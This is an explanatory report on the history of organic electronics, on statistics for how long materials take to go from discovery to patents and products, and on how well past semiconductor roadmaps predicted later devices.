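Most plastics are insulators. Polyacetylene is a chain of carbon atoms joined by alternating single and double bonds. In the mid-1970s, Alan Heeger, Alan MacDiarmid and Hideki Shirakawa began studying films of it that looked like silver but did not conduct. Exposing the films to iodine vapour raised their conductivity by up to ten million times, according to the Nobel Foundation's *… and a Nobel medal in gold*. The iodine pulls electrons out of the chain, leaving holes that can move along it.

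The three published the discovery in 1977 and shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2000. Even this date is debatable, because another group had reported a conducting polymer made from tetraiodopyrrole in 1963. Around the time of the prize, Scientific American's *Nobel in Chemistry* listed antistatic layers for photographic film, screen shields and "smart" windows among the uses already common or in development.

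### From a thin film to a phone screen

Organic crystals can also give off light when a current passes through them, but in the 1960s this took hundreds of volts. In 1987 Ching Tang and Steven Van Slyke at Kodak reported an organic light-emitting diode (OLED) that worked at less than 10 volts. Its two organic layers were together only about 100 nanometres thick. One carried holes and the other electrons, so the charges met near the boundary between the layers and released their energy as light.

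Pioneer sold a car stereo with a small single-colour OLED display in 1997, and Sony sold an 11-inch OLED television in 2007. In 2024 manufacturers shipped roughly 780 million OLED panels for smartphones, slightly more than they shipped liquid-crystal panels. OLED has been much less successful in televisions, where it accounts for about 6 million of the roughly 200 million sets sold each year.

Charge moves slowly through these materials, but a screen does not need it to move fast. The time a charge takes to cross a layer is roughly

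*t* = *L*² / (*μV*)

where *L* is the distance, *V* is the voltage and *μ* is the mobility. At 5 volts and a very low mobility of 10⁻⁵ cm²/Vs, a charge crosses 100 nanometres in 2 microseconds. A screen that refreshes 120 times a second allows more than 8 milliseconds. In a transistor with a channel 10 micrometres long, the same charge would need 20 milliseconds.

Organic light-emitting diodes (OLEDs) faced weaker competition than a new transistor does, because silicon emits light very poorly. The established alternative was the liquid-crystal display, which needs a separate lamp behind it. Oxygen and water damage the organic layers, but manufacturers can seal a whole screen under glass or a protective film.

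Each pixel still needs transistors to control its current. In *Recent advances in organic field effect transistors*, Abanoz and Dimitrakopoulos (2014) wrote that organic transistors had not yet reached commercial products, unlike organic light emitters. They thought the main reason was probably competition from other thin films that manufacturers can deposit over large areas. Amorphous silicon, the usual choice for liquid-crystal displays, has a mobility of 0.1 to 1 cm²/Vs, and zinc oxide reaches about 10.

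### Hopping between molecules

The organic transistor also has several possible starting dates. Abanoz and Dimitrakopoulos list a first sign of the field effect in small molecules in 1964 and in a polymer in 1983. Researchers at Mitsubishi Electric made a polythiophene transistor in 1986, with a mobility of about 10⁻⁵ cm²/Vs. By 1997, films of pentacene, a molecule of five joined carbon rings, had reached 1.5 cm²/Vs, more than 100,000 times higher. The best film in the 2014 review reached 17 cm²/Vs and a single crystal of rubrene reached 43, compared with about 1,400 for electrons in a silicon crystal.

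The gap comes from how the solids hold together. Atoms in silicon form strong bonds in all directions, so an electron can spread over many of them. Organic molecules only touch their neighbours weakly, and a charge usually has to hop from one to the next. Abanoz and Dimitrakopoulos give the hopping rate as

*k* = (4π²/*h*) × *t*² × exp(−*λ*/4*k*_B*T*) / √(4π*λk*_B*T*)

Here *t* is the transfer integral, an energy that measures how strongly the electron clouds of two neighbouring molecules overlap. The reorganisation energy *λ* is the energy needed to change a molecule's shape and surroundings when a charge arrives. Doubling *t* quadruples the hopping rate, while doubling *λ* from 0.1 to 0.2 electronvolts cuts it by nearly three quarters.

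With a *t* of 0.05 electronvolts and a *λ* of 0.1 electronvolts, a charge at room temperature hops about 5 × 10¹³ times a second. If each hop covers half a nanometre, the mobility is about 5 cm²/Vs. Hopping is only a rough description of the best crystals, but this estimate is close to what good films achieve. Chemists can improve both energies, but they have no obvious way to raise mobility by the remaining factor of several hundred.

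Some improvements also make the molecule less stable. Adding rings to molecules in the family that includes pentacene raises the mobility, but it also raises the energy of the outermost electrons, from −5.7 electronvolts in the three-ring molecule to −4.7 in the six-ring one. Oxygen can then remove those electrons more easily. Replacing some of the carbon rings with rings that contain sulphur has produced molecules that have high mobility and are more stable in air.

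### Fast transistors and slow circuits

The chip industry's roadmap, ITRS's *Emerging Research Devices* (2005), gave 1.7 kilohertz as the highest frequency yet reported for organic circuits on plastic. Typical devices were 100 micrometres across and ran at 10 volts. The 1.7 kilohertz figure came from a 2000 paper and was already a poor guide to what organic circuits could do. Fix, Ullmann and colleagues at Siemens had reported polymer ring oscillators running at more than 100 kilohertz in *Fast polymer integrated circuits* (2002). A ring oscillator is a loop of inverters that keeps switching itself between 0 and 1, which makes it a standard speed test.

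*Fast organic electronic circuits based on ambipolar pentacene field-effect transistors* (2001), from Bell Labs, reported a speed of 11 megahertz in circuits made from single crystals. The journal retracted it in 2003, after an inquiry found that one of its authors, Jan Hendrik Schön, had committed scientific misconduct. The reported speed, about 100 times that of the Siemens circuits, was a false milestone, like the result in the retracted Majorana paper.

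Complete processors are much slower than ring oscillators. *An 8-bit, 40-instructions-per-second organic microprocessor on plastic foil* (2012) describes a chip meant for everyday objects, where it could act as a timer or simple calculator. The chip had 4,000 organic transistors on two square centimetres, according to The Engineer's *Imec researchers create simple plastic microprocessor*. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had only 2,300 transistors but could run about 90,000 instructions a second. Degans (2014), in *Thin-film hybrid oxide-organic microprocessor*, reports that Imec and its partners later built a processor with a 2.1-kilohertz clock, but it used organic molecules only for the transistors that carry holes and a metal oxide for those that carry electrons.

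Individual transistors have improved much more. The usual measure is the transit frequency, the highest frequency at which a transistor can amplify a current. *A Very‐High Frequency Solution‐Processed Organic Field‐Effect Transistor* (Losi, van Oosterhout and colleagues, 2026) reports 135 megahertz at 22 volts. The record for this type is 160 megahertz, but that transistor needs 40 volts and uses a polymer that is unstable in air. Euvrard's (2022) commentary in *Nature* describes a different design, a bipolar transistor made from crystalline rubrene, with an estimated transit frequency of 1.6 gigahertz.

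These figures are not clock speeds. Losi and colleagues built their transistor for radio circuits, on a ceramic that carries heat away, and they note that it leaks too much current when off to be good for logic. Zschieschang and Klauk (2025) solved this problem in *Flexible low-voltage organic transistors with a transit frequency of 40 MHz*. Their transistors have channels 300 nanometres long on flexible plastic, work at 3 volts or less, and carry 10¹⁰ times as much current when on as when off.

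| Year | Organic device | Speed | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Circuit on plastic | 1.7 kHz | Circuit frequency |
| 2002 | Polymer ring oscillator | Over 100 kHz | Circuit frequency |
| 2012 | 8-bit processor | 40 per second | Instructions |
| 2014 | 8-bit processor, partly metal oxide | 2.1 kHz | Clock |
| 2022 | Bipolar transistor | 1.6 GHz | Estimate for one transistor |
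| 2025 | Flexible transistor | 40 MHz | Calculated from an inverter's switching time |
| 2026 | Solution-processed transistor | 135 MHz | One transistor |

Better molecules would not help short transistors much, because the metal contacts now limit them. Zschieschang and Klauk give the transit frequency as

*f* = *μV* / [2π*L*(*L* + 2*L*ₒ)]

where *L*ₒ is the length over which the gate overlaps each contact, 100 nanometres in their devices. Their semiconductor has a mobility of 1 cm²/Vs, which at 2 volts would give about 210 megahertz. Contact resistance lowers the effective mobility to about 0.2, and the frequency to roughly the 40 megahertz they measured. Losi and colleagues lose even more. Their semiconductor blend reaches about 10 in long transistors but only 0.6 in a channel 1.1 micrometres long.

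The organic inverter that Zschieschang and Klauk tested switches in 12 nanoseconds. An addition on Nikonov and Young's 32-bit CMOS adder takes as long as about 220 of its NAND gates switching one after another. At 12 nanoseconds per gate, an organic version would take 2.7 microseconds per addition, about 30,000 times as long as the CMOS adder.

It is also hard to make thousands of such devices alike. Single crystals give the highest mobilities, but *Organic Semiconductor Single Crystals* reports that variations in size, thickness, orientation and contacts produce large differences between transistors. Höppner, Kheradmand‐Boroujeni and colleagues (2022) write in *High‐Frequency Operation of Vertical Organic Field‐Effect Transistors* that the fastest organic transistors often rely on unconventional processes that do not meet industry's needs for scale, integration and reliability.

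Arm and PragmatIC built PlasticARM, a flexible 32-bit processor from 2021, on a plastic sheet and ran it at up to 29 kilohertz. Its transistors used indium gallium zinc oxide, the same kind of metal oxide that controls the pixels in many OLED televisions. They were not organic, although the chip often appears in discussions of organic computing. PlasticARM is therefore evidence that a rival material suits flexible logic better than organic semiconductors do.

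### Electrochemical transistors as artificial synapses

Much current work on organic computing tries to imitate nerve cells rather than achieve high speed. Its main device is the electrochemical transistor, which dates from 1984. This device has a liquid or gel containing ions between the gate and the channel, in place of a solid insulator. Xiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Organic Electrochemical Transistors for Neuromorphic Devices and Applications*, explain that a gate voltage drives ions into the whole thickness of a soft polymer channel, changing how well the channel conducts. An ordinary transistor controls only a thin layer at the channel's surface.

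This makes the device very sensitive. The change in current for each volt on the gate is

*g* = *μC** × (*WT*/*L*) × *V*

where *C** is the capacitance per unit volume, *W*, *T* and *L* are the channel's width, thickness and length, and *V* is the gate voltage beyond the threshold. The best-known polymer, PEDOT:PSS, has a *μC** of about 400 F/cm·V·s. A square channel 100 nanometres thick would have a *g* of 2 millisiemens at half a volt, several thousand times the value for a square channel in Zschieschang and Klauk's technology. But a thicker channel also has to take in more ions, which makes it slower. Xiang and colleagues give response times of 20 microseconds for PEDOT:PSS and 67 for a newer polymer.

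In an artificial synapse, the channel's conductance stores one weight of a neural network. An input voltage produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from many synapses add up on a shared wire, so the array multiplies and adds without fetching the weights from a separate memory. Pulses on the gate adjust the weight by pushing ions into or out of the channel. The first organic version, in 2015, had only a brief memory. *Organic Transistor‐Based Neuromorphic Electronics and Their Recent Applications* attributes this fading response to the slow movement of ions between the salt water and the channel.

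A 2017 device kept its setting and used 10 picojoules each time it switched. That is about as much as Horowitz's older figure for reading the nearest on-chip memory, and 14 times what an H100 uses for one sixteen-bit operation. The switching energy would matter little in a trained network that rarely changes its weights. Size is a harder problem. Each device covered 1,000 square micrometres, so a billion of them, enough for a small language model, would cover a square metre even without wiring. Smaller devices should also use less energy.

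Reported endurance varies widely. Xiang and colleagues cite a 2023 inverter that lasted more than 50,000 cycles. In 2019, Elliot Fuller and colleagues reported polymer synapses that lasted more than a billion write-and-read operations at over a megahertz. A long training run can update each weight up to about a million times, so a billion operations would be enough, but 50,000 cycles might not be. However, Fuller's team connected only nine synapses in its array.

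Logic circuits made from electrochemical transistors are slower still. In *Vertical organic electrochemical transistors for complementary circuits*, a ring of five inverters ran at 17.7 hertz, a delay of 5.6 milliseconds per inverter. Artificial neurons have similar speeds. None of the nine designs that Xiang and colleagues compare fires more than about 150 times a second, and the most efficient uses 4.7 nanojoules per spike, enough energy for an H100 to do more than 6,000 sixteen-bit operations.

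These speeds are adequate for working with living tissue, where neurons fire at similar rates. Researchers have connected these devices to a rat's vagus nerve and to Venus flytraps. The materials suit this work because they are soft, operate at low voltage and tolerate salt water. Medical sensors or implants could plausibly become products long before AI hardware does.

### One field, several scores

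As with graphene, whether organic electronics is a hit depends on the question.

| Question | Result by 2026 | Years since 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Has it reached any electronic product? | Hit, with an OLED display in 1997 at the latest | 20 |
| Does it provide the light in mainstream screens? | Hit, with more smartphone panels than liquid crystal in 2024 | 47 |
| Does it switch signals in mainstream processors? | Miss | 49 and counting |

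The 1977 discovery of conducting polymers has arguably reached AI hardware already, because these polymers are common in the capacitors that steady the voltage on computer circuit boards. But they do none of the computing, so being inside an AI server is too loose a test of whether a material has become computing hardware.

The hit rate also depends on how discoveries are counted. If the whole field counts as one discovery, the rate is 100% for products and 0% for processors. If conducting polymers, OLEDs, organic transistors and electrochemical synapses count separately, two of the four clearly succeeded as products and none as processors. OLEDs are good evidence that organic materials can survive mass production, but weak evidence about organic logic, because processors need charge to move faster than pixels do.

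A forecaster also has to apply the same definition of computing hardware to other materials. If giant magnetoresistance counts because disk drives use it to read bits, it is hard to exclude the OLED screen of a laptop. If only the transistors of mainstream processors count, both are excluded, and hafnium dioxide is the only one of the materials whose histories appear here that qualifies.

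## Statistics on lags and success rates

Large samples could show how long a typical material takes to reach commercial use and how many materials never do, which histories of single materials cannot. But one of the field's most enduring figures, a 20-year gap between discovery and commercial use, comes from a very small sample.

### The 20-year rule

In 1995 Thomas Eagar, a metallurgist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave nine examples, from the mid-nineteenth century to the late twentieth, of materials that took about 20 years to get from discovery to market. Wadia drew on Eagar's article in slides for the Materials Genome Initiative, a US programme that aims to halve development times. The examples on the slides include Teflon, Velcro, polycarbonate, lithium-ion batteries and gallium arsenide.

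People now quote a figure for the lag without the examples behind it. Yang's *Scaling Materials Discovery with Self Driving Labs* gives an average of 20 years from laboratory to deployment. The National Academies' *Setting the Scene* gives 15 to 20 years for a new material, compared with 2 to 5 years for a consumer product.

Nine cases of a 20-year gap show that such gaps happen, but not that 20 years is the average or even the most common value, because they are not a random sample of all the materials that laboratories have developed. Fast cases are just as easy to list. Neodymium magnets went into production in 1986, two years after their discovery. An aluminium-cerium casting alloy took three years, a stiffer aluminium for phone bodies probably took about one, and the lead-free solder now standard in electronics took twelve. Those four average 4.5 years, but they are not a random sample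 either, so their average is no better as an estimate.

The fast materials met a need that manufacturers already had. For example, regulators in Europe and Japan were forcing lead out of solder. Eagar's materials offered new abilities, so someone also had to develop products that used them. By this reasoning, a topological wire that replaces copper could have a shorter lag than a Majorana qubit, which needs a new kind of computer around it. But this pattern comes from 13 hand-picked cases, and it doesn't show whether either technology will succeed.

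Carbon fibre is another material whose lag depends on the chosen end point. According to McKinsey, its core technology dates from the mid-1960s. It took more than 20 years to be used appreciably in commercial aircraft structures, and more than 30 to become the main material of one, the Boeing 787. Meanwhile, producers sold it for military and sporting goods. A National Academies study of materials development gives a range of 10 to 25 years for a new material to replace an old one completely. Because the range measures complete replacement, it supports Eagar less than it seems to.

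NIST's *Quantitative Benchmark for Time to Market (QBTM) for New Materials Innovation* (2016) found no consistent method for measuring these times, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone has halved them. It proposes four stages with defined start and end points. Timing starts when someone states an intention to find a material for a given use, and ends when the first commercial application uses the finished product. NIST renamed the first stage from "discovery" in an early draft to "design" after studying a steel and a phone glass, whose developers had worked towards a target from existing knowledge. Under these rules, timing for polaritons would start only when someone set out to build a device with them, not when Weisbuch found them by accident.

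### Tracing papers to patents

Patents provide a far larger sample because a computer can follow their citations to earlier work. In a 2017 paper in *Science*, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones traced the references in 4.8 million US patents to 32 million research papers. Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017) explains how they measured a paper's distance from a patent. A paper that a patent cites directly has a distance of 1, a paper cited by that paper has a distance of 2, and so on.

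Chains of citations linked 80% of the papers with at least one citation to a later patent, and 61% of the patents to an earlier paper. These chains were typically two to four citations long. Patents in nanotechnology, biomaterials and computer science were the most likely to cite papers, while mathematics papers were the least likely to be cited directly by a patent. Patent applications came an average of about six years after the papers they cited directly, and indirect links usually formed within 20 years. Jones concluded that discoveries are "paying off in a couple of decades, not 50 or 100 years".

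The 80% counts cited papers with any link to a patent, direct or indirect, so it should not be read as a success rate. Du, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Patent citations to scientific papers as early signs for predicting delayed recognition*, note that patents directly cited only 1.41 million of the 32 million papers, or 4.4%. They also cite an estimate that about 21% of papers have never been cited. On that estimate, papers with any link to a patent would make up roughly 63% of all papers, 14 times the share with a direct link.

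Long chains of citations can form almost by chance. Suppose patents picked 4.4% of papers at random, and *n* later papers built on a particular paper, either directly or through others. The chance that a patent cites at least one of those later papers is

1 − (1 − 0.044)ⁿ

which is 36% for 10 later papers, 80% for 36 and 99% for 100. Real citations cluster by subject, so this is only an illustration. But a paper with a few dozen descendants could easily have a patent among them without having contributed anything to the invention.

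A patent's direct citation of a paper is better evidence. Kellogg Insight reports that universities and non-profit institutions wrote nearly 80% of the papers that patents cite directly, while the patents came mostly from companies. Direct citations therefore seem to reflect some of the movement of knowledge from laboratories to industry.

### Lags in particular fields

Average lags differ widely between fields. *Linking Science and Industry* (2025) cites a lag of three to four years for nanotechnology. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023) examined patents that cite research on human-computer interaction and found that the cited papers were 10.5 years old on average. The standard deviation was 6.8 years, so lags of 4 and 17 years were not unusual. The average lag was 11.8 years for references that inventors supplied and 6 years for those that patent examiners added.

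*Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations* (Perrons, Jaffe and Le, 2020) covers energy patents filed between 1970 and 2015. For clean energy, the average time from a paper's publication to the patent application rose from about five years in the 1980s to about eight in the most recent decade. For "dirty" technologies, such as those that burn fossil fuels, it was about 11 years in the most recent decade. Only 2.8% of the patents cited any paper that the team could trace, so these averages describe a small minority of energy inventions.

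The averages also depend on how researchers weight the citations. Perrons and colleagues counted every citation equally, so patents with many references had more influence. Suppose one patent cites a single 20-year-old paper and another cites nine five-year-old papers. The average is 6.5 years if every citation counts equally, but 12.5 years if every patent does.

It is also unclear how much of the rise reflects slower use of science. The average lag tends to rise as a field ages, because a young field has no old papers to cite. If its first papers appeared in 1980, a patent filed in 1985 cannot cite any that are more than five years old. This could explain part of the trend in clean energy and human-computer interaction. It is a less convincing explanation for the recent trend towards citing older science that *Relying on recent and temporally dispersed science predicts breakthrough inventions*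 (Ke, Teng and Min, 2024) found across nearly 3.7 million US patents in all fields.

### Why a patent link is not a product

A patent can come years before a product, as Grünberg's did for giant magnetoresistance. Perrons and colleagues divide innovation into three overlapping stages: researchers produce knowledge, inventors turn it into something that works, and companies turn that into something people will buy. A patent citation gives evidence only about the middle stage. For a computing material, the last stage includes integration, yield and lifetime testing, which often take most of the time and money.

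The evidence is imperfect even in the middle stage. Applicants cite papers partly because leaving out relevant earlier work can endanger a patent, so a cited paper may describe work that the invention differs from rather than work it uses. Patent law requires inventors to reduce an idea to practice, but Perrons and colleagues point out that patents vary greatly in how close anyone has come to building a working device. The link between a patent and the technology it supposedly covers can also be weak.

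Counting patent links can also underestimate how many discoveries become products, because companies keep many inventions secret and never patent them. A material could reach a factory without appearing in these statistics. The count is therefore not a reliable upper or lower limit on the true number.

### Papers that people ignored for years

Some discoveries look like failures for a decade or more before anyone uses them. Anthony van Raan, who studies citation patterns, calls the papers that report them "Sleeping Beauties". By his definition, a paper must average no more than one citation a year for ten years, and then at least five a year for the next ten. *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (2016) examined 389 such papers in physics and found that patents cited 62 of them, or 16%. The first patent citation came 1 to 29 years after publication, and 13.7 years after on average.

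The 16% is nearly four times the rate for all papers, but the comparison is unfair because a paper needs at least 50 citations to count as a Sleeping Beauty, while the group of all papers includes those that nobody ever cited.

In a fairer comparison, Du and colleagues ranked about 20,000 papers from *Science* and *Nature*, each with at least 200 citations, by how late the citations came. Patents cited 99 of the 200 most delayed papers and 70 of the 200 least delayed, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Among the papers that patents cited, the delayed ones had an average of 40 citing patents each, and the least delayed had 8. But six of the 99 delayed papers had more than 300 each, which made up at least 45% of that group's total. About a third of the 99 had only one or two.

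Patents cited 69 of the 99 delayed papers before other scientists began to notice them. Inventors may therefore see the use of a neglected result before researchers do, although some of these patents may not have influenced the later revival.

*Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) found a continuous range from mild to extreme neglect, so there is no natural age at which to write off a discovery. Anyone calculating a hit rate has to choose a cut-off, and will count some late successes as failures. But most Sleeping Beauties in physics had no patent citations, so long neglect is little reason for optimism.

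The table lists the lags from these studies. The averages are not strictly comparable, because most cover every cited paper, while the last covers only the first citation that each paper received.

| Field or sample | Average lag from paper to patent (years) |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 3–4 |
| US patents in all fields, direct citations | About 6 |
| Clean energy, most recent decade | About 8 |
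| Human-computer interaction | 10.5 |
| "Dirty" energy, most recent decade | About 11 |
| Long-ignored physics papers | 13.7 |

### Unfinished cases

Every sample of lags leaves out products that do not exist yet. Suppose 20 discoveries are made in the same year. Eight become products, after 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 years, and the other 12 never do. The true average lag is 22.5 years and the success rate is 40%. An observer who looks after 20 years sees only four products, with an average lag of 12.5 years and a success rate of 20%.

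| Years since the discoveries | Products so far | Average lag so far (years) | Apparent hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 7.5 | 10% |
| 20 | 4 | 12.5 | 20% |
| 30 | 6 | 17.5 | 30% |
| 40 | 8 | 22.5 | 40% |

The average lag and the hit rate are both too low until the last product appears. A forecaster who relies on them will expect products too soon and will expect too few discoveries to eventually succeed.

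Unfinished cases can also create a false trend. If discoveries from 1980 and from 2000 followed exactly this pattern, an observer in 2020 would calculate an average lag of 22.5 years for the first group and 12.5 for the second, and development would seem almost twice as fast for the second group. Something similar may have happened in van Raan's data, where the average lag fell by about five years between papers from the early 1980s and those from the early 1990s. By 2016, a paper from 1980 had had 36 years to appear in a patent, compared with only 22 for one from 1994.

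Researchers have tried several ways around the problem. *Linking Science and Industry* gives every paper the same ten-year window. This treats old and new papers alike, but the study acknowledges that the window may be too short for slow cases. In the example above, it would include two of the eight products.

*Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* instead starts with patents and looks back at the papers they cite, because a paper without a patent citation may still get one. This avoids having to wait for future citations, but it underestimates lags when a field is growing, because recent papers outnumber old ones. If the number of discoveries grew by 4% a year and their lags followed the same pattern, looking back from the products of a single year would give an average lag of about 17.5 years instead of 22.5.

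A better method, common in medical research, is survival analysis. It keeps each unfinished case in the sample and records that its lag is longer than the time elapsed so far. Applied to the example after 20 years, it would give a 20% chance of a product within 20 years, which is correct. No method can identify from the same data which four discoveries will succeed later and which 12 never will.

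### The missing denominator

Calculating a success rate requires counting the failures, and nobody keeps a register of them. Perrons and colleagues describe "tremendous attrition" between knowledge, working devices and products, but they give no figure for it. Tracing a successful product back to the science behind it is easy, but following every discovery forward would mean tracking thousands of materials that researchers stopped writing about.

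Many of those materials were never tested because nobody paid for the tests. In *From academic discovery to industrial applications*, Bryce Meredig of Citrine Informatics, a materials-data company, says an investor could put $100 million into a materials company over ten years before learning whether its product suits a market. He says a software company might need only $1 million and a year or two. A low success rate could therefore mean that most new materials do not work well enough, or that few investors were willing to fund the testing.

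There is no agreed unit of discovery either, so the hit rate for the same products can vary widely depending on what is counted as a discovery, as with organic electronics. Papers are easier to count, so the 4.4% rate for direct patent citations is well defined. But thousands of papers can cover one material, and a patent citation doesn't mean that the material became a product.

McKinsey's *Chemical innovation* (2013) offers one of the few estimates of commercial success. It counts a project as a success if its income, discounted at the company's cost of capital, exceeds the investment. For companies taking an existing product line into a new market, it gives a success rate of 30–40% and a time to market of two to seven years. The times come from data on 35 products and interviews with heads of research. The success rates come only from the interviews, and managers may remember successes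 better than failures.

These projects had also passed the hardest selection, which is getting a company to fund them. To estimate the hit rate for discoveries, a forecaster would have to multiply McKinsey's success rate by the share of discoveries that companies take up. A 35% success rate would give a hit rate of 3.5% if companies take up one discovery in ten, and 0.35% if they take up one in a hundred, but nobody knows which share is closer to the truth. New computing materials may also succeed less often than extensions of existing chemical products.

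Three years after his article on the 20-year gap, Eagar (1998) wrote in *The Quiet Revolution in Materials Manufacturing and Production* that the growth of several advanced materials, including alternatives to silicon, "has not come close to the claims of a decade ago". He thought companies were more likely to make money by producing an existing material more cheaply than by finding one with better properties. But he was comparing the size of industries with earlier predictions, not counting discoveries. He also named optical fibres, flat-panel displays and compound semiconductors as notable new industries, so a group of materials could fall far short of its forecasts and still include several successes.

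## Past roadmaps compared with what happened

Eagar compared the size of whole industries with their predicted size. The chip industry's roadmaps allow a closer check, because they give numbers and dates for individual devices. Many of the dates in the main series, the ITRS, have passed.

### Twelve devices rated in 2005

For its 2005 chapter on emerging devices, ITRS polled a working group on six new memories and six new switches. Members rated each device from 1 to 3 on eight criteria. Five concerned the device itself: room to shrink, performance, energy efficiency, reliability, and gain (for a memory, the contrast between a stored 0 and 1). The other three were operating temperature, compatibility with existing factories, and compatibility with existing chip designs. On the first five, a 3 meant substantially better than the silicon expected at the 22-nanometre generation, or than the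 memory the device would replace, a 2 meant comparable, and a 1 meant about twice as bad.

The table adds up the average ratings, which gives a total between 8 and 24.

| Candidate in 2005 | Total | Lowest rating | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory storing charge on tiny crystals | 20.6 | Reliability, 2.2 | In some microcontrollers since the early 2010s |
| Flash-like memory with a layered insulator | 20.1 | Room to shrink, 2.2 | No separate product, but 3D flash uses a related insulator |
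| Ferroelectric transistor memory | 19.5 | Room to shrink, 1.9 | No mainstream product |
| Resistive memory | 19.3 | Reliability, 1.9 | In small memory chips and some microcontrollers |
| Polymer memory | 17.4 | Performance, 1.5 | No mainstream product |
| Molecular memory | 16.0 | Reliability, 1.4 | No mainstream product |
| Nanotube and nanowire transistors | 19.5 | Reliability, 2.1 | No nanotubes in mainstream processors, but silicon nanosheets are a relative of nanowires |
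| Resonant tunnelling devices | 15.7 | Room to shrink, 1.5 | No mainstream product |
| Single-electron transistors | 14.7 | Reliability, 1.2 | No mainstream product |
| Molecular switches | 14.5 | Gain, 1.5 | No mainstream product |
| Ferromagnetic logic | 14.0 | Performance, 1.3 | No mainstream product |
| Spin transistors | 13.9 | Gain and reliability, 1.2 | No mainstream product |

ITRS called the first four memories "quite promising" and saw similar promise in only one group of switches, nanotubes and nanowires. Two of these five favourites clearly reached the market, and none of the other seven did. The working group therefore got the order roughly right, but this is weak evidence of skill, because two technologies picked at random from the twelve would both be favourites 15% of the time.

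The nanowire entry could count as a third success, because the newest processors use nanosheets, which resemble wide, flat nanowires. But the chapter mainly covered wires that grow in random places and then need sorting and positioning. Manufacturers instead etch nanosheets out of layers on the wafer, and the channel is still silicon.

The totals are also easy to misread. A device that matched silicon would get a 2 on each of the first five criteria and a 3 on each of the other three, for a total of 19. ITRS labelled any total above 18 and up to 20 "slightly better" than silicon, so that device would have earned the label. Adding the ratings also lets a high rating on one criterion offset a fatal weakness on another. Spin transistors scored 2.4 for operating temperature, but that cannot make up for their 1.2 for gain, because a switch without gain cannot drive the next one.

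Members rated each device on the assumption that its development would succeed, so a high total reflected how good they thought the finished device would be, not how likely anyone was to finish it. ITRS warned that very few memory research projects had ever led to practical devices.

ITRS chose the twelve candidates from the most active areas of research, using the number of recent papers as a main criterion, so the list partly reflects popularity. It had just removed phase-change memory because it was too mature, and it treated MRAM as a prototype that no longer needed rating. Both became products, so the list leaves out two of the roadmap's more accurate judgements. ITRS also noted that writing MRAM with spin-polarised current could save energy, and embedded MRAM now works this way.

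### Estimates for 2016

The same chapter estimated how several technologies would perform in 2016. If nobody had measured a device, the estimate came from physical principles.

| Technology | Shortest cycle time (seconds) | Smallest feature | Energy per operation (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon CMOS | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8 nm | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Molecular | 10⁻⁸ | 1 nm | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Plastic | 10⁻⁴ | 100 µm | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
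| Optical | 10⁻¹⁶ | 200 nm | 10⁻¹² |
| Quantum | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10 nm | 10⁻²¹ |

Nobody had a molecular processor in 2016, so the estimates for the first of these rivals can't be compared with a real device. The energy estimate was doubtful even in theory. It was 10⁻²⁰ joules, or about 2.4 *k*T at room temperature, but the chapter says elsewhere that a switch needs an energy barrier of around 10 *k*T to stop heat from flipping it. A molecular switch could use less energy than its barrier only by recovering some of the energy put into it.

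For plastic electronics, the chapter gave cycle times of 0.1 to 1 millisecond. The partly organic processor of 2014 was within that range, with a 2.1-kilohertz clock, or a cycle of about 0.5 milliseconds. Simple circuits were already faster, since Siemens had passed 100 kilohertz in 2002. The chapter's energy figure, 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, looks like a mistake. At the 10 volts that ITRS called typical, it implies a capacitance of 0.04 attofarads. That is about a thousandth of the capacitance of Nikonov and Young's CMOS transistor, even though the plastic device is thousands of times as long.

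The optical estimate for energy was too high, at least for laboratory switches. The polariton transistor published in 2013 needed about 37 femtojoules of laser light per switching time, 1/27 of the 2016 estimate, excluding cooling and losses in the laser. The shortest optical cycle, a tenth of a femtosecond, is much shorter than a single oscillation of visible light. It makes sense only as what ITRS called an "effective" time, which takes into account that a machine does many operations at once.

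The quantum figure is also an effective time, based on factoring large numbers. No quantum computer could usefully do that in 2016, when IBM put a five-qubit machine online. The estimate described what a large quantum computer might do if one existed, so its accuracy is still unknown.

### The 33-gigahertz processor

The clearest error in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) was its forecast of silicon clock speeds. It forecast a cycle time of 3 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds for 2016, which means a clock of about 33 gigahertz, or between 29 and 40 if the figure was rounded to one digit. Desktop processors sold in 2016 ran at about 4 gigahertz and IBM's mainframe processors at about 5, so the forecast was too high by a factor of about eight for desktop chips.

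*ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) reproduces similarly mistaken projections from four years earlier. The roadmap had been much more accurate over short periods. Design & Reuse (2001) reported that chipmakers were reaching the clock speed that the 1999 edition had set for that year.

| Edition | Target year | Forecast clock (GHz) | Fastest ordinary desktop processors (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 2001 | 2.1 | About 2 |
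| 2001 | 2010 | 11.5 | Under 4 |
| 2001 | 2016 | 28.8 | About 4 |
| 2005 | 2016 | About 33 | About 4 |

The power that a chip uses for switching is roughly

*P* = *aCV*²*f*

where *C* is the total capacitance, *a* is the share of it that switches in each cycle, *V* is the voltage and *f* is the clock frequency. For decades, manufacturers lowered the voltage as transistors shrank, which let them raise the frequency without overheating the chip. By the mid-2000s they could not lower it much further, because the transistors would have leaked too much current when off. At a constant voltage, raising the clock of a 90-watt processor from 4 to 33 gigahertz would increase its power to about 740 watts.

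An early warning sign came in July 2005, when Bob Doering of Texas Instruments described the proposed new roadmap as "significantly more aggressive" on several measures (*Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005)). Naffziger (2006) showed processor speeds levelling off near 4 gigahertz. The 2007 roadmap cut the expected growth in clock frequency from about 17% a year to 8%, partly to keep chips below 200 watts. By 2011, power was limiting the growth of computing performance in general (National Research Council, *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011)).

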